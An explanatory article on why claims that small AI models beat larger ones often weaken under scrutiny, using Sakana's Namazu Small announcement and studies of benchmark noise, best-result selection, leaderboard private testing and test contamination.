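# Why benchmark claims for small AI models often fail to hold up

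## What is being claimed when a small AI model "beats" a large one?

Small AI models are neural networks that are far smaller or cheaper to run than the strongest systems of their day. Developers regularly announce that one of them matches or beats a model many times its size, usually based on a test score or a striking demonstration. Many of these results are weaker when other people run the tests, though some hold up well. To judge which claims are reliable, a reader needs to know how companies measure models and how much factors other than the model affect the published scores.

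A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a computer does arithmetic with the parameters to produce each token. More parameters let a model store more facts and patterns, but they require more memory and electricity. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of the network for any one token, so engineers quote both total and active parameters. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, which anyone can download, include Super, with 120 billion total parameters and 12 billion active, and Nano, with 30 billion total and about 3 billion active.

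In 2026, "small" has no fixed cutoff and can mean anything from a few million parameters to tens of billions. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025), which solves puzzles, has 27 million. The label also depends on the comparison. A 120-billion-parameter model is the large one in some comparisons, but it is much smaller than the model that Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active.

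### Scores, demonstrations and capabilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), for instance, is a list of 1,000 short factual questions. Models answer from memory, deliberately cut off from search engines and other tools, and the score is roughly the share they get right. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains, for a similar test, that blocking web search gives a clearer view of what a model retained from its training.

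A score is evidence about a capability, meaning what a model can do across a whole kind of task, including tasks nobody has written down yet. The gap between score and capability can be wide. OpenAI's researchers limited the 4,326 questions in the original SimpleQA to ones with short answers because those are easy to grade. Their paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), leaves open whether a model that improves on short questions also gets its facts right in long answers, which is what most people would want to know.

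A demonstration is usually weaker evidence than a score because it shows only one run, or a few, and the maker picks which to show. It can prove that something is possible, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

Showcase performance is how a system does in the examples, runs or tests its makers chose to present. Measured performance is how it does on tasks its makers did not choose, over enough trials to estimate a success rate. A benchmark score can be either. When a company picks the tests, runs them and publishes the results, those results are showcase performance, however precisely it reports them.

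### The Namazu Small announcement

On November 25, 2026, the Tokyo company Sakana AI made a typical claim. Its *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) reported that a new 30-billion-parameter model averaged 60.1 across 25 benchmarks, compared with 56.2 for Nemotron 3 Super, a model four times its size. Two days later, the journalist Faisal (2026) covered the result under the headline *Sakana's 30B Namazu Small Beats Nvidia's 120B Nemotron Super on 25 Benchmarks*, which is easy to read as a win on all 25. The article itself, however, notes that Sakana reported all the figures itself, that nobody had published an independent evaluation, and that the company had released neither the model's parameters nor an interface for testing it.

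So the 60.1 is showcase performance. Sakana did, however, publish all 25 results, losses included, and anyone can redo the arithmetic.

| Category (Sakana's grouping) | Tests | Namazu Small, 30B | Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | Tests on which Namazu Small leads Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9 | 59.9 | 54.6 | 49.3 | 5 |
| Working from supplied text, following instructions | 8 | 67.1 | 56.4 | 53.9 | 7 |
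| Knowledge | 8 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 47.6 | 1 |
| All | 25 | 60.1 | 56.2 | 50.2 | 13 |

Namazu Small leads on 13 tests and trails on 12. The median difference is a tenth of a point, so the two models are level on a typical test from this list. Namazu Small's average lead of just under four points comes from four very large wins: 37.4 points on BrowseComp, a web-research test, 26.0 on the Japanese reading test LLM-jp LongBench, 21.4 on TMG-CQA and 19.2 on FaithEval. Without those four, Super is ahead by 0.4 points on average. Removing only Namazu Small's best results is a little unfair, and if its four heaviest losses are removed too, it leads by 2.6 points. Its wins are bigger than its losses, but they are concentrated in searching and in reading supplied documents.

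This kind of average gives every test the same weight, so the choice of tests strongly affects the result. Sakana wrote that it had trained the model for everyday conversation, web search and long documents, and most of its tests fall in the last two areas. None of them cover mathematics or programming. Nvidia's own report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), covers both at length and includes a score of 90.2 on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It is not known how Namazu Small would do in either area.

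The next column to the right in Sakana's table gives a fairer comparison, with Nvidia's finished version of Nemotron 3 Nano. Sakana built Namazu Small by further training Nano's pretrained base, which is the network after its initial training on a large body of text. Nvidia's finished version is therefore a natural baseline, meaning a simpler or existing method that a new system must beat on the same task for its result to mean anything. Namazu Small beats it on 22 of 25 tests and by almost ten points on average. Since the two models have the same size and starting point, Sakana's training very probably accounts for much of the difference, at least on the kinds of task Sakana chose. A stricter baseline would also use the same training data. Nvidia did this in *Nemotron-H* (2025), where it trained a conventional model on exactly the same data as its new design. The new design scored higher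 on 7 of 15 tests and came within a point on 4 more. The better-supported claim in Sakana's table is arguably that its model improved on one of the same size by almost ten points.

### What a search tool does to the comparison

On SimpleQA Verified, Namazu Small scored 6.8 and Super scored 18.1. If the scores are read as percentages of right answers, that is about 7 questions in 100 against 18. On the Japanese counterpart, they scored 8.0 and 24.9. Namazu Small also scored slightly below Nano on both tests, so Sakana's extra training did not improve the model's recall of facts and may have weakened it. Sakana AI conceded that performance on knowledge tasks "did not improve much".

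Namazu Small's one win in that category is on AA-Omniscience, by 44.8 to 32.5, but that test can be scored in more than one way. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports accuracy separately from "non-hallucination", which rewards a model for declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Nvidia's new 30-billion-parameter model scores 17.5 on accuracy and 68.9 on non-hallucination. Sakana gave a single figure without stating which measure it used. A model that has learned to decline more often could score higher on some versions of this test without knowing anything more. Given the SimpleQA results, that seems at least as likely as Namazu Small having learned many more facts.

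When models can use a search engine, they no longer need to have memorized the facts being tested. They need to write a good query, recognize when the first results are useless, try again, and read what comes back. These skills respond well to targeted training and seem to depend less on model size. A small model that leads on such a test is useful to a company that will always run it with search switched on. But "beats a model four times its size" then means "is better at looking things up", which is a narrower claim than most readers will take from it.

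Search also involves the harness, the software around a model that feeds it information, limits its choices, stores memory and carries out its actions. The choice of harness affects scores a lot. Nvidia tested the same model, Super, in three harnesses on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to repair, and got 60.5, 59.2 and 53.7. That spread is wider than the gap between Sakana's two averages. With the newer Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia raised the score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, from 62.7% to 71.9% by running several copies of the model in parallel and having the system check its own work.

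For BrowseComp the harness could matter even more. Nvidia's new 30-billion-parameter model used about 140,000 tokens per question, and some harnesses trim or condense old material so that such long searches can continue. This is called context management. Nvidia states that it used none when it tested Super and got 31.3. Sakana AI (2026) published its sampling settings and its model's context length, but did not name its search tool or say whether it managed context. It measured Super at 36.1, higher than Nvidia had, so there is no sign that it put Super at a disadvantage. Its harness may still have suited its own model better because the two were developed together. BrowseComp-Plus offers a partial check because it replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents. The lead there drops from 37 points to 12, which is still a clear win.

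Sakana also compared itself with the older pair of Nemotron models, although Nvidia had published Nemotron 3.5 in October, a month before Sakana's announcement. The new generation includes Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model that starts from the same Nano base as Namazu Small. Using the older models probably made little difference on BrowseComp, where Nvidia reports 39.5 for Lightning, far below Sakana's 73.5, although the two figures come from different harnesses. Nobody will know whether it mattered on other benchmarks until someone runs both models side by side.

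### Five things that can raise a result

Namazu Small ran with a setting that makes the model pick each token partly at random. A seed is the number that fixes such random choices, in training or in a test, and changing it changes the result. Nvidia ran each benchmark for Nemotron 3.5 Super at least twice and averaged the results, but a compressed copy of the model still beat the original by 55.7 to 50.0 on GDPval, a test of office work. Compression discards precision, so most of that gain is probably luck. Sakana reported neither the number of runs nor a margin of error, and four of its 13 wins over Super are by less than a point and are best read as ties.

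Luck is one of five things, besides general ability, that can lift a reported result:

1. Chance alone can put one model slightly ahead of another on a given day.
2. Selection inflates a result when developers try many versions, settings or tests and publish the ones that came out best.
3. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data, lets the model score by recall on problems it could not otherwise solve.
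4. The harness can do part of the work for which readers credit the model.
5. A weak comparison, with a rival that is outdated or poorly set up, or with no simple baseline at all, makes an ordinary result look remarkable.

None of these requires bad faith, and a developer may be unaware of several at once. Contamination is the hardest for an outsider to judge. LLM-jp LongBench, the source of Namazu Small's second-largest win, draws on datasets that anyone can download, so any developer's training data might include them. Nothing suggests that this happened at Sakana. A held-out test would settle the matter, because developers cannot train or tune a model on questions they never see.

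Large models benefit from all five as well. Claims about small models deserve more scrutiny because, other things being equal, more parameters help. A claim that a small model beats a large one could mean that somebody has found a better way to train, or that other things were not equal.

### Why small models attract so many claims

Cost is the main reason. A team that starts from an open model doesn't have to do most of the training itself. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting Nemotron 3 Super for Welsh and British use with about 0.7 billion tokens of training data. Nvidia pretrained its Ultra model on 20 trillion, some 28,000 times as many. Sakana's further training was presumably heavier than Jupiter-N's, but it also began with a network that Nvidia had already paid to train. Small models can also be trained to imitate the predictions of large ones, a technique called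 distillation. Nvidia trained Lightning this way for a trillion tokens, using the 120-billion-parameter Super, so some of what a small model can do comes from a large one.

Low entry costs attract many developers, and not all of them are building chatbots. Jev, a decision model announced in September 2026, returns a choice, score or probability from options supplied to it and writes no text.

Nearly all the developers making these claims are selling low cost. Sakana plans to offer Namazu Small to companies that want to run a model on their own machines. Those customers will want to know what they give up by not renting a larger model, and it helps Sakana to be able to answer "nothing, on average." Even Nvidia, which sells the hardware that large models need, advertises this way. It presents Nemotron 3.5 Super as surpassing its own Ultra on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, with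 about 4.6 times fewer active parameters. A year earlier, it had pointed out that its 56-billion-parameter Nemotron-H outscored the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on 4 of 10 shared tests.

Developers have little reason to announce a small model that performs about as well as its size would suggest, so the public mostly hears about unusually good results. With dozens of teams and hundreds of benchmarks, some small model will beat some large one on at least one benchmark at almost any time, whether or not anyone has learned to build better small models.

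## How much can chance and picking the best result inflate a score?

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and a model may get the same question right with one random seed and wrong with another. Every score therefore has some random error. The typical size of this error is easy to calculate, and on some of the most popular tests it is larger than many of the leads that developers announce.

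### The error in a single score

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average is then p. Right answers lie 1 − p above it and wrong answers lie p below it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). For n independent questions the variances add up to np(1 − p). The score is the number of right answers divided by n, and dividing by n shrinks the variance by n², to p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error:

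standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the test were repeated 100 times with fresh questions, about 95 of the resulting intervals would contain the true accuracy.

The AIME, a school mathematics competition, has 30 questions a year. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points, so scores between 32% and 68% would not be unusual. The standard error falls to 2.2 points with 500 questions and 1.6 points with 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many questions. An 11-point gap between two models near 50% on the AIME is less than one standard error of the difference and could easily be luck. Nemotron 3 Super also led Namazu Small by about 11 points on SimpleQA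 Verified, but with 1,000 questions that gap is almost eight standard errors.

The formula combines two kinds of randomness that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures separately. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have suited the model better or worse. If two models never vary their answers and get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right, rerunning them would give the same scores, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order. Error bars based only on reruns leave out data noise, and Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench for computing theirs that way.

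The formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one the formula gives.

### The best of several tries

Suppose a developer runs the 30-question contest ten times and publishes the best result. If every answer is an independent coin flip, the true accuracy is 50% and the runs scatter around it with a standard error of 9.1 points. If a single run has probability F of staying below some score, all ten stay below it with probability F¹⁰. This equals one half when F is 0.933, so on a bell curve the median best score is 1.50 standard errors above the average. The mean best score is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard errors, or 14 points. The developer can therefore expect to publish about 64% for a model whose true accuracy is 50%.

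The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. A system that wins 20% of its games has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of losing ten in a row. After recording ten games, its maker therefore has about an 89% chance of having at least one win to show.

| Tries | Expected best, in standard errors above average | Best score on 30 questions (true accuracy 50%) | Best score on 500 questions (true accuracy 50%) | Chance of at least one win (true win rate 20%) |
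|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 55% | 51% | 36% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 61% | 53% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 64% | 53% | 89% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 67% | 54% | 99% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 73% | 56% | over 99.9% |

Picking the best result can inflate a demonstration much more than a score. The coin-flipping model's best score in a hundred tries is only 73%, well short of perfect. But a recording of one win looks the same whether the system wins every game or one in five. Even a system that wins 1% of the time has an even chance of winning at least once in 69 games. Viewers therefore need to know how many games the maker played. Ten wins in ten games, with no games left out, would put the true win rate above 74% with 95% confidence.

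The coin-flip figures for scores are an upper limit, because a real contest includes some questions that a given model always gets right and others that it always gets wrong, and its results on these don't vary between runs. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Two-thirds of the variance in scores then comes from randomness in the model's answers and one-third from the choice of questions. On a 30-question contest, scores would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and the best of ten runs would average about 61%.

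### Where the picking happens

Besides seeds, a developer can pick among checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), prompts, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The developer can also choose which benchmarks and rival models to include in the published table.

Picking the best result is often ordinary engineering. Customers benefit when a developer compares two prompts and ships the one that works better. But if the developer uses the same questions to choose the winner and to measure it, the winner's score includes whatever luck helped it win. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

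*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes a case involving MIPROv2, a program that writes and selects prompts automatically. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' queries, the program compared its candidate prompts on 16 questions. The winners appeared to gain 5 points, but on held-out questions they scored 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt, give or take 0.9. The apparent gain was therefore exaggerated by 6.6 points. Sixteen questions can barely separate the candidates, and in some runs six to nine of them tied for first place. With 256 questions the exaggeration fell to 2.4 points, although with so few runs that improvement could itself be chance. On another task the larger set clearly helped, raising the real gain from 5.8 points to 11.4.

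A winner's curse can arise even if every developer runs its model once and publishes the result, because the top of a leaderboard is selected for having the highest score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect by drawing random samples of tasks from a benchmark, ranking the models on each sample, and measuring how far each sample's winner exceeded its own score on the full set. They applied this method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. It had 173 entries at the time, two of which shared first place at 79.2%, and they estimated that 0.9 points of that score was luck. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

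If all 173 entries had been equally good and independent, the luckiest one's score would have been almost 5 points too high. The real effect is much smaller, probably because most entries had no chance of ranking first and the leaders tend to solve the same tasks. Xu and colleagues checked their correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top-ranked model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

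The choice of comparison model can matter more than any of this. Oat-Zero, a small mathematics model from 2025, scores 73.5% on the MATH500 test. That is 21.8 points higher than the raw base model its developers started from, which scores 51.7%. But it is 1.2 points lower than the finished version that the base model's own makers had already released, which scores 74.7%.

### Small reasoning models, retested

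The Oat-Zero figures come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which retested a group of related claims about small models. Early in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models that it had trained on the written-out reasoning of a much larger one. Other teams trained these further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer, and several announced large gains in mathematics.

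To measure how much chance alone could change a score, the researchers first ran nine models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, using 20 different seeds for each and keeping the hardware, software and settings the same. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME and up to 13 on AMC 2023, a contest of 40 questions. The paper's text describes this as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure can't be right, because independent answers to the AIME's 30 questions have a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points. The paper's results list standard deviations mostly between 3 and 7 points for the AIME. Fifteen points is more likely the difference between a model's good runs and its bad runs.

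Other details that few readers would think to ask about also moved the scores:

- Changing the temperature shifted results by up to 15 points.
- Running the same model on five computing clusters with different hardware produced differences of up to 8 points on the AIME, even after averaging over several seeds.
- One 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.2 under one testing program and 17.7 under another, while a second model scored 26.6 under both. Each figure averages only three seeds, so part of that gap may also be chance.

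The researchers then tested everyone's models with the same procedure, using the best settings for each model and ten seeds on the small contests. These results are for models with 1.5 billion parameters, all of which started from the DeepSeek model in the top row. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's model (baseline) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 52.4 ± 0.4 |
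| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 53.2 ± 1.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 53.7 ± 0.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 51.8 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 53.9 ± 1.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 54.9 ± 0.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 56.5 ± 0.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 55.5 ± 1.1 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement for Open-RS or STILL-3. A lucky run probably doesn't fully explain the reported Open-RS gains, because the developers generated 32 answers to each question. They may have picked a favourable checkpoint or measured the baseline under conditions that put it at a disadvantage.

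DeepScaleR beat the baseline by about 8 points on both years of the AIME, and the researchers call it the only one of these models with robust gains across the tests. That seems a little too harsh on FastCuRL's results, which they suspect reflect overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to the older contest and its gains did not carry over properly to the newer one. FastCuRL beat DeepScaleR on three of the paper's six tests, and its 3.3-point deficit on the 2025 AIME is less than two standard errors.

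Gains held up much better when teams trained 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, as DeepSeek had. Averaged over ten runs, one such model, OpenThinker, scored 30.5 on the 2024 AIME, against 12.3 for the model it started from, and 26.0 against 7.3 on the 2025 contest. Both gains are more than 18 points, far larger than a change of random seed could produce.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

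A leaderboard can also let developers pick their best result before the public sees any. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by the company LMArena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points to about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, documents that some companies tested many unpublished variants on Chatbot Arena and then released only the one they preferred. From January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. According to the conference version, one provider that tested 27 variants published only one model, which ranked second.

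To estimate how much picking the best result inflates a score, the researchers simulated a company that draws variants' scores from a bell curve and keeps the highest. They report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. They also ran a live experiment with models from Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. When they entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, the two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or teams between them. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

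LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects much of this. LMArena argues that the simulated gain depends entirely on the width the researchers chose for their bell curve. In its own simulation, which starts from real Arena data, the luckiest of 50 identical variants gains only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that advantage shrinks as more votes come in. It also argues that the gap between the two identical copies is noise, because their confidence intervals overlap. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a company find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for. On fairness, LMArena replies that it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer may submit private variants, subject to capacity.

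A rough calculation supports the operators' estimate of how much luck can inflate a score. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate is 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 points on the Arena scale. The best of 50 should then score about 14 points too high, which is close to the operators' figure of 11 and far below 100. Luck can inflate scores more when models have fewer votes, and the two identical copies had intervals of about 20 points either way.

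That doesn't settle the whole dispute, because the variant that wins on the Arena is the one its visitors like best, and it may not be the best of the 27 at anything else. A reader who sees only the published score also doesn't know that 26 other variants existed. LMArena promised that when a company has tested more than ten models in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model has collected 2,000 fresh votes. The fresh votes correct for luck, which was the smaller part of the problem.

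### Which benchmarks reach the announcement

A developer can run every test once, with no tuning, and still choose which results to show. Suppose a developer compares two equally good models on 25 independent benchmarks. The newer model will come out ahead on at least ten about 89% of the time, and an announcement showing only ten of those wins would look like a clean sweep. Sakana did better by reporting its losses too.

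Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, looked at how much companies' choices of benchmarks overlap. They recorded every benchmark highlighted in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared for only one model. Developers had also fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models.

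The most popular benchmark, the 2025 AIME, appeared in just under half of the announcements. It was also one of the noisiest available, because it has only 30 questions.

Companies also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or of the ability to work as an agent. Two companies can therefore both claim to lead in "reasoning" based on tests that have little in common.

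These figures show how much freedom developers have to choose which results to report, but not how often they use it to hide bad ones. Baack and colleagues studied announcements and left out technical reports, where companies often publish more results. Their sample includes models that generate images, sound or video, which share few tests with models that write text. New abilities also need new benchmarks, and tests of planning and software tool use spread quickly during 2025. Proving that a company selected favourable results would require seeing the ones it left out.

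### Ways to get a more reliable number

Running more seeds is the simplest remedy. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten for small benchmarks, with both the average and the spread published. This reduces only prediction noise. Their DeepSeek baseline varied by 4.8 points between runs on the 2024 AIME, and averaging ten runs reduces that to 1.5. The formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for a model at that level, which implies about 6.7 points of error from the choice of questions that more runs can't reduce.

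Comparing two models question by question makes it easier to tell a real difference from chance, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose one model answers 530 of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 500. If the scores are treated as independent, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 points and could easily be due to chance. But suppose both models are right or both are wrong on 920 questions, and the first model alone is right on 55 of the other 80. Only those 80 questions help show which model is better. The standard error of the difference falls to 0.9 points, which makes the first model's lead convincing.

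Statisticians call comparing two models question by question a paired comparison. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points before the gap is statistically significant. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing together with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The method requires the result for every question, but most announcements give only averages.

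Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, rechecked a published table of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Even with that many questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were too small to distinguish from chance using only the average scores. This result includes a correction for the 36 possible pairs of models, because comparing more pairs produces more differences by luck. Paired data, which record how each model did on each question, might have been enough to distinguish some of the three gaps from chance.

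Confidence intervals also need to cover every important source of variation. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grades depend on which model does the grading and how its instructions are worded. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses Chatbot Arena data to show that intervals which ignore this variation become less reliable as the number of questions grows, because they keep narrowing around an estimate that may be slightly wrong. A testing procedure designed to average out this variation cut the room for gaming the benchmark by roughly 43%.

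None of these methods stops a developer from picking the best result afterwards. To prevent that, the developer has to use different questions for choosing and for measuring. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose freezing a shortlist of prompts or programs once tuning ends, then testing them on questions that weren't used in tuning. They use some of the new questions to set each candidate's weight and the rest to compute the score. They repeat this over many random splits and make only the comparisons they specified in advance. In their experiments with eleven open models, this procedure sometimes changed whether a tuned prompt was judged better than the default.

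A full test plan would also name the benchmarks, the rival models, the settings, the number of runs and the smallest lead that will count as a win before anyone sees a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a useful additional check in which the same model is run against itself. If this comparison regularly produces a "winner", the procedure's error bars are too narrow. A developer can do all of this in private, but outsiders can rely on it only if the developer publishes the plan before the results or leaves the testing to an independent evaluator.

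## Do small models score worse on questions they cannot have seen?

Extra runs and published test plans don't help if a model was trained on the questions. Some small models do score worse on fresh questions, but in the most careful comparison the worst of them lost about 8 points, so most of its score was real. Contamination is only one reason a good score may not carry over to other work.

### How a test gets into a model

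The simplest way for a model to see a test question in advance is for its training text to include a copy. Developers train language models on text collected from the web, which includes pages on the code-sharing site GitHub that store test problems beside their official solutions, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues note in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Developers usually try to delete the copies by searching the training text for runs of words that also appear in a test question. That search misses paraphrases, which can keep a problem's numbers, method and answer while changing most of the other words.

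Synthetic data can have the same effect. Developers often have a language model write practice problems based on existing ones. If the existing problems come from a test, or closely resemble it, the practice set will contain near-copies that a word search won't find. And if a larger model has memorized a test's solutions, a small model trained on its answers may learn some of them, even if the developer never opened the test.

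Narrow tuning differs from contamination and is legitimate. A developer trains a model intensively on one kind of task, such as contest problems with a single numerical answer, without using any test questions. The model gets better at such problems, including new ones. A reader who takes the score as a measure of "reasoning" will expect it to get better at writing proofs or explaining a contract too, but it may not. A narrowly tuned model still does well on new questions of the same kind, where a contaminated model tends to do worse, but it does worse on other kinds of task.

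### A fresh copy of a school arithmetic test

GSM8k, which OpenAI published in 2021, is a set of word problems for schoolchildren that need only basic arithmetic. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that memorization accounted for part of those scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a new version, GSM1k, to check this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human annotators looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones with a set number of steps, without help from any language model. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where their answer differed from the intended one. After further checks, 1,205 of the 2,108 new problems remained.

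The team also compared the difficulty of the two tests, since harder questions could explain a drop in scores on GSM1k. People shown four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 from GSM8k, which suggests the new test was, if anything, slightly easier. Two older models trained only on text from before GSM8k scored about the same on both tests.

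The largest drops were about 8 points. With 1,205 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of 1.2 points, so chance can't explain drops that large. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new questions, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

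Zhang, Da and colleagues think the large models probably avoided a drop because they were strong enough to solve the new problems, not because their training data was cleaner. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If that explanation is right, the same leak will raise a small model's score more than a large one's, because the large model would have got most of the leaked questions right without it.

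The small models still did well for their size. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems, but it solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. A claim that Phi-2 matched the larger model at school arithmetic would have held up on the new problems.

Leaked questions don't fully account for the drops, either. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k, since a high probability suggests that the model trained on it. The correlation between this probability and the size of the drop was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral-based model, had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign the text an especially high probability. The researchers suspect that the system that graded its reasoning during training had passed on GSM8k's solutions. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, even though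 their published training data contained a few GSM8k problems. Developers may also have collected training problems that resembled the test, or kept whichever checkpoint scored best on it.

### Cutting the questions short

If test questions leak into a base model's training data, they can affect everything that other teams build on that model. Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models became the usual starting point for research on training small models to reason. Wu and colleagues tested them by giving them the first 60% of a problem and counting how often a model reproduced the remaining 40% word for word.

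| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the text, which is hard to explain except by memorization. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the model, it got 2% right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Alibaba acknowledges possible contamination in its technical report on Qwen2.5-Math, because the training and validation problems in the MATH collection are so similar.

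These results cast doubt on any MATH-500 score from a model built on Qwen2.5, but they don't show that the models are bad at mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also beat Llama on randomly generated arithmetic problems, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it is probably the stronger model.

### Training on a coin flip

A month earlier, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) had found that one of the same models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning even when wrong answers were rewarded or rewards were given at random. The model scored 49.4% before training. Rewarding right answers raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched a known wrong one raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers by the equivalent of a coin flip raised it by 21.4.

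Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse when trained with random and incorrect rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from these rewards, but its gains were much smaller on newer questions. On the 2024 AIME, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points to its score. On the 2025 contest, written after the model's training data ended, the flawed rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

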